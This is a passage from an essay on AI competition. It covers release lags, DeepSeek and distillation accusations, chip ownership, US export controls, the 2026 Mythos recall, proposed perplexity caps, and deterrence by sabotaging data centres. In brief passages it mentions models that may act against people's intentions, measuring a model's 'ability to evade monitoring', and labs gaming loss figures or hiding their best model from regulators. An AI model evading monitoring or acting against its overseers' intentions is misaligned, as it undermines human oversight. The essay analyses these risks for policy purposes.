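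Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after the Anthropic model it matched. Suppose Anthropic had also held that model for 114 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had held Kimi for 30. The real gap between the two companies would have been 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days, more than twice the gap between the releases. If both had waited equally long, the two gaps would be the same. The gap between releases therefore understates the real gap only if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. That seems likely when a leader spends months on safety tests, and certain if it never releases its best model.

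A company can be many months ahead of every developer that publishes its models' parameters but only weeks ahead of its closest rival, which is usually another company that keeps them private. Between February 5 and April 8, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index. Each score has a margin of error of several points, too large to tell with confidence which model was best.

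### How DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1

The best-known case of catching up began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Raschka measured R1's lag as 130 days, the exact time between the two releases. On the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 still fell 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with a revised version in May.

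DeepSeek also seems to have used much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and o1 about ten times as many. The figure for o1 is speculative, because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the additional training.

General software progress could explain much of the tenfold difference. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, 130 days of progress accounts for a factor of 2.3. But most of the compute went into the underlying models, which were released further apart. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek released V3, the basis of R1, in December. Seven months of progress accounts for a factor of 3.8, leaving a factor of about 2.6 unexplained. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. At twofold a year, seven months of general progress explains only a factor of 1.5,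 while at fiftyfold it explains almost the whole difference.

Distillation might account for some of the rest. Epoch AI considers DeepSeek's speed easier to explain if software improves several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also distilled a lot. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek of using American models to produce training data for R1 and V3 from late 2024. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of that data.

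But the agencies' list of the models involved is weak evidence about the original R1. It doesn't include o1, and at least eight of the twelve models on it came out after R1. The agencies say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled GPT-4o, which is also on the list, but that wouldn't have taught R1 to reason like o1. Epoch AI points out that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error.

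DeepSeek's own methods also helped. Epoch AI highlights one that reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and another that reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by scoring each answer against others to the same question. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much compute these methods saved. They are also part of general software progress, so adding them to the factor of 3.8 could count the same gain twice.

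General progress was probably the largest of the three, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the rest came from distillation and how much from DeepSeek's own ideas. None of these estimates includes the knowledge that training a model to reason would work, which may have been the most valuable thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI. Several other laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks, though this is hearsay.

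### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, the agencies made the same accusation against five other Chinese companies: Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that the six companies together extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They also allege that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy. Moonshot allegedly used large amounts of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

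China's government rejected this. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson crediting China's progress to technological self-reliance. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. The commerce ministry's defence is easier to support because distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models.

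People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an American official who said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

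Distilling a model can take only a few billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in a full training run. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. How well the new model performs depends on its size. On a test of PhD-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

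Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times as far across a broad range of skills, but probably not ten times. A threefold gain would make up for about half of a tenfold compute deficit, measured in doublings. Distillation could then be the largest single reason that Chinese developers are close behind, as the American official said, even if other factors together matter about as much, as the insiders said.

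If software improves tenfold a year, a threefold gain also equals almost six months of progress, so followers might fall that much further behind if American companies managed to stop distillation. Stopping it would be difficult. The agencies recommend watching for unusual accounts and subtly altering the answers they receive, but a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team needs to ask an expensive question only once, because it can keep and reuse the answer.

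Distillation is much less useful for overtaking than for catching up. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that companies that distill American models "can never get ahead of us". Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had used about 5,000 of o1's answers to train a Chinese model, similarly warned in November 2024 that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Bessent's claim is too strong if a developer uses distillation to catch up cheaply and then adds an important idea of its own.

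### What a lag is worth in compute

If software improves tenfold a year, three months of progress is worth 10<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.8, times the compute, and six months is worth about 3.2 times. With Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year, three months could be worth from 1.2 to 2.7 times.

This is only a rough guide to the value of a lead, because it treats the whole lag as a difference in methods. Leading models also improve because developers use more compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows fiftyfold, and the leading model has about 2.7 times as much of it as a model three months behind.

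Two very different followers could have that deficit. One has as much compute as the leader, so its methods must be 2.7 times less efficient, or about five months behind. The other has a tenth of the leader's compute, so to be only three months behind, it must be getting 3.8 times as much out of each chip, through its own methods or through distillation. American restrictions make it hard for Chinese developers to buy advanced chips, so they are probably closer to the second case. If they got more chips and kept the same efficiency, they could quickly catch up with the leader or even overtake it, though they would gain less from distillation as they approached the models they were learning from.

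### Why cheap access to last year's AI is not equal power

Followers also benefit because any given level of AI quickly becomes cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the cost of computing. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

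OpenAI made both models, so followers weren't undercutting a leader. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance. As with the cheaper training that Pilz and colleagues studied, falling prices let a small state run more copies of last year's AI, but a large state can do the same and also has a better model.

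More copies of an older model may not be able to do what a newer one can. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI research, observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. In AISI's tests of a simulated attack on a company's network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. The extra runs would be worth little if they all failed at the same step. On average, V4-Pro completed fewer of the attack's 32 steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

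Older AI can still do harm, though, for example by attacking software that hasn't yet been repaired. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find weaknesses before everyone has similar abilities. A leader that doesn't use this time gets little protection from being ahead.

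### How research behind closed doors could lengthen leads

The biggest uncertainty is what happens if the leader uses AI to speed up its own research and doesn't release the results. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought such gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Leading companies could then pull further ahead even if their share of the world's compute stayed the same.

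Secrecy would block several of the ways methods spread. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't use, and fewer people would know the methods if AI systems had developed them. Thieves could still take the results, and rivals could still rediscover them, but rediscovery might be much harder if the original discovery had taken the equivalent of thousands of years of research and no product existed to show that it was possible.

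A lead could also become more valuable without lasting any longer. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations of a fully automated laboratory, software progress typically starts at eight times its usual speed. A rival three months behind such a laboratory would be two years of ordinary progress behind. If ordinary progress raises efficiency tenfold a year, that is a hundredfold difference in efficiency, compared with 1.8-fold for a three-month lead today. If a shortage of experimental compute limited the speed-up to three times, the difference would still be about 5.6-fold.

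Two things could keep leads short. The leading companies are so close together that several might automate their research within weeks of one another and speed up at almost the same time. Secrecy is also expensive, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales that would pay for more chips, though a company that expected to get far ahead might accept that loss for a few months. All the recorded gaps come from years when developers usually sold their best models to the public within months of training them, so those gaps are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer stopped selling its best models.

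## Who owns the chips, and what governments can control

A company that keeps its best models to itself still needs chips to run them and must obey the government of the country it works in. Bostrom assumed in 2017 that compute was fairly widely distributed, that money could buy it and that governments could control it to some extent. Today a few American companies own most of it, and many foreign buyers need the American government's permission as well as money. Government control has turned out to be stronger than Bostrom suggested, mainly in the case of the American government.

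### Who owns the world's AI chips

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI bases these estimates on company accounts, analysts' reports and capital spending (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

The United States produces about 26% of the world's economic output. Even if no other American owned any chips, the country would have about seven times as much AI compute per dollar of output as the rest of the world. Output is only a rough guide to wealth, but if compute followed wealth as closely as Bostrom expected, the ratio would be much closer to one.

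Other owners' 29% of the world's compute is still equivalent to about 5.8 million Nvidia H100s, almost as many as the whole world had a year earlier. The five companies also rent out much of their compute, which lets far more people use it than own it.

Poleg found in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database. Bostrom's premise that compute is spread widely across countries is therefore more accurate for running AI than for training the most advanced systems.

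Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI estimates that the five big owners accounted for only about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. They own 71% of all compute largely because Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Those chips depend on the same supply chain as Nvidia's, since TSMC manufactures both using ASML's lithography machines. Huawei is the main exception, because American export controls keep it from using TSMC.

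### Whether a rich state can buy its way in

Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. A state that wanted 5% of the new capacity would have to spend about $50 billion a year. A few governments with large oil funds could afford that, but most could not.

Money may not be enough even for those few. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Bahrain in these groups, which also include the other wealthy Gulf states. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because the US government feared that buyers there would pass chips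 on to China.

Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence in those five countries. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world for its size, yet an American cloud company can put chips there more easily than a Singaporean company can buy them. Singapore would gain jobs and nearby computing power, but the American government could still give orders to the chips' owner.

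Some conditions also apply after a sale. If the owner of a data centre abroad starts renting significant compute to Chinese companies, later transfers of chips for that use need a licence, even if the original sale was for something else. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that Washington should use its programme for promoting AI exports as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Under that approach, a rich state might have to offer political concessions as well as money.

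A rich state without chips can probably buy them if it is on good terms with the United States and starts early. Bostrom's description of compute as "quite fungible with wealth" fits American companies much better than foreign governments.

### How far the United States can hold China back

China is the clearest test of whether a hardware limit lets one existing power restrain another, because it has plenty of money, many capable researchers and several developers close behind the leaders. Morrison Foerster says American export controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022.

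| Date | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Began its current series of controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| November 2023 | Required licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce that rule |
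| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of some powerful chips to China case by case |
| May 2026 | Reminded exporters that the 2023 requirement still applied |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of chips by Chinese companies and repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The January 2026 change covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, it came with a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. The rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required independent testing of each shipment and a list of remote users in China and several other countries. For a while, Chinese companies could therefore buy some advanced compute, but they got less for their money than their American rivals.

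Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that a Chinese company's foreign branch needed a licence to receive advanced chips, but a branch that rented computing time received no chips. BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way.

The rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. Grok 4's training run would take them about 52 years at 40% of their theoretical speed.

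The rule counts linked data centres as one, but a company could rent 700 chips at each of several separate sites. This would help little with a single enormous training run but much more with research, since many experiments need fewer than 1,000 chips. The rule should therefore slow the training of large Chinese models more than the search for better methods.

BIS regulates the renting of compute indirectly, through its controls on chip exports. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants to keep growing. It would matter less if advanced AI were only a few months away, because an owner that already had enough chips might not care about losing later deliveries.

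Early reports suggest the restrictions could hurt Chinese AI developers. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost its overseas access entirely. If each new Moonshot model is two months behind the leader at release and the leader improves steadily, then with a release every six months, Moonshot's lag grows from two months to eight before the next model, and averages five. With one release a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. This three-month increase in the average assumes that each new model is still only two months behind at release, which is optimistic for a company with less compute.

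The people making this forecast may want the controls relaxed, and Moonshot might find other chips. But the forecast and the persistent gap between Chinese and American models together suggest that the United States can hold China back by months, perhaps a year, which could be decisive in a fast transition. A hardware limit could therefore help one existing power at the expense of another, whereas Bostrom mostly treats existing powers as a group.

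Changes in American policy may weaken the controls more than Chinese evasion does. The same administration relaxed the rules in January and tightened them in November. A law would be harder to reverse. Introl reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would also restrict renting chips. In early December, the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that Congress was considering tougher chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

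### How Washington controlled the release of two companies' models

The American government also spent much of 2026 learning how to control software. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told security agencies to build a secret test of AI models' hacking ability. Developers could then volunteer an unreleased model to find out whether it was powerful enough to fall under the government's new framework (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release.

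The order expressly avoided creating a licensing system. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order created a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need. Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a law to support it.

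On June 12, the Commerce Department used an existing law to apply export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version of the model that Anthropic had released to the public. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as a directive to halt foreign use, but Americans lost access too, perhaps because Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality. Conner reports that the models returned on July 1.

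OpenAI was more cautious two weeks later. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a wider launch on July 8.

Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

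The delays were short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and even if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, it grows only about 13% in that time. The ease with which the government imposed the delays matters more. In less than two weeks, it went from a voluntary framework to removing a leading company's best models from the market, without a new law. A company that had found a decisive method would be in a weak position against a government willing to do this, at least if the company needed customers.

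It is less clear who was exercising this power. The Department of Defense had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected officials were more interested in punishing the company than worried about the model. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes American AI policy as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election. If existing powers keep control of AI this way, a few officials might hold most of that power, leaving little for Congress or voters.

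### What the government did not control

Foreign governments had no say in the decision to withdraw Anthropic's models. Any that depended on Fable lost it overnight, even if they were close allies of the United States. Owning chips wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic kept the model's parameters private. Conner notes it is still unclear whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A state that wants to be sure of keeping its AI therefore needs its own chips and a model nobody else can switch off.

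Open-weight models are the easiest to get. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters. The best open-weight models now come from China, so America's customers can use them to get around its software controls. RANE expects the restrictions on American models to help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad.

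*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the government little room to regulate open-weight models at home.

The 2026 actions also concerned who could use finished models. They didn't limit what Anthropic or OpenAI could do with a model inside its own laboratory, where a software intelligence explosion would begin. Under a framework built around releases, a developer that never released its best model might never have to show it to the government. And a test of hacking ability wouldn't measure how much the model was speeding up its developer's research.

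Export law may restrict work even inside American laboratories. It generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if the person is in the United States, so a broad order could stop a company's foreign researchers from using the company's own model. The government could also send people into the building. But officials would have to know that something important was happening there, and a company with a fast-growing lead might need to keep quiet for only a few months.

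### Why limits on compute lose their force

Governments have often tried to identify important models by the compute used to train them. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, would have controlled closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. This threshold is simple, and a regulator can apply it before training starts, but it doesn't measure software, the other input to AI progress.

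At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $210 million. The table shows how quickly the same capability would fall below the limit, assuming a dollar also buys 1.5 times as much computing each year.

| Years later | Operations if efficiency triples yearly | Cost | Operations if it grows tenfold yearly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
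| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | $210 million | 10<sup>26</sup> | $210 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $47 million | 10<sup>25</sup> | $14 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $10 million | 10<sup>24</sup> | $0.9 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $2.3 million | 10<sup>23</sup> | $60,000 |

A regulator could lower the limit each year, but would then have to supervise more and more developers, many of them with harmless models. The limit can also miss important advances when they first appear. By Epoch AI's estimates, o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which introduced a way of reasoning that changed the field, each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

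Compute limits remain useful for finding the largest developers, but they would fail badly in a software intelligence explosion. A laboratory whose methods became a thousand times as efficient could train a far more capable model with the same number of operations as it used for its last one, and a regulator counting operations would see no change.

### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare the models themselves by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

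Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI backed the idea, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because perplexity falls when either chips or methods improve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR researcher, speaking personally, who thought perplexity was "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

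A limit on perplexity covers only pre-training. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress, which came mostly from teaching models to reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker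 model first.

Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot this trick easily but might miss subtler ones.

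Kaplan's third concern was that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply exactly under a real limit, since developers would try harder to improve everything the limit didn't cover.

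Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on perplexity would also leave researchers free to look for better methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang of unused algorithmic progress. If methods became three times as efficient during a year-long limit, the first developer to break the agreement could use the whole gain at once, and so could a rival that had stolen the methods. A pause meant to prevent a sudden jump could therefore make one more likely, although Larsen and colleagues still think the extra time would be worthwhile. They would prefer an agreement that also restricted research on pre-training methods.

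This would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips from the outside, but to check a claim about perplexity they would need to run the model and perhaps read the training code and data. The same difficulty applies to Kaplan's preferred additions: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A government could demand this kind of access from companies on its own soil, and Washington has shown it can pressure them. Getting access to laboratories in a rival country would be much harder.

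### Whether states could deter one another

States that can't inspect each other's projects might threaten them instead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state seems to be nearing overwhelming superiority through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly damaging training runs, then attack data centres openly with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. Since each state expects this, none tries to race ahead alone.

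The proposal could let an existing power keep its influence without winning the race or even owning many chips. China, for example, might be able to damage American data centres even if it couldn't buy enough American chips. But the threat would favour states with strong militaries and hackers, so it wouldn't preserve influence in proportion to wealth, and a rich country with neither would depend on an ally.

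Deterrence is easiest to imagine in a hardware-constrained transition, because the leading project needs enormous compute, probably in a few large sites that rivals can find. Even private researchers can learn a good deal about these sites. Epoch AI, for example, estimates xAI's compute from data on the capacity of its data centres. Rivals could watch a site grow for years, and destroying it would delay the project until the owner replaced the chips.

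In a software-constrained transition, the important event is the discovery of a new method, which satellites can't see. The chips needed to exploit it are already in ordinary data centres around the world, running chatbots and business software. A rival might not know which data centres to attack, or that it had a reason to attack. The method would also survive an attack if the developer kept a copy elsewhere.

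If a rival state destroys half of a laboratory's chips, one doubling of software efficiency makes up for the loss. That doubling takes about three and a half months if efficiency grows tenfold a year, or about two weeks if automated researchers have made software progress eight times as fast. The real delay would be longer, because the laboratory would also have fewer chips for research. Still, to keep the laboratory behind, the rival would have to attack repeatedly or destroy most of the chips at once, and each attack would bring the two states closer to war.

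Deterrence depends on knowing what a rival can do and being able to stop it, but not entirely on visible data centres. Spies inside a laboratory could reveal its capabilities without satellite pictures. Voluntary publication might help too. Pachocki accepted that releasing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer view of its progress, and foreign governments can read the same figures. But developers choose which models to report, and a laboratory that was secretly far ahead would have good reason to leave out its best one.

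A state that sees only part of a rival's progress might attack a project that was no threat, or wait too long, until the rival's AI could defend the data centres and strike back. Faster software progress makes waiting too long more likely. If advanced AI turned out to need only a gaming chip, as *Foom & Doom 1* suggests, there would be no data centre worth attacking.

Successful deterrence would also leave the world divided among several powers with advanced AI. Bostrom thought this had its own dangers, because some future technology might make attack much easier than defence, and the more independent states had it, the more likely one of them would be to use it.
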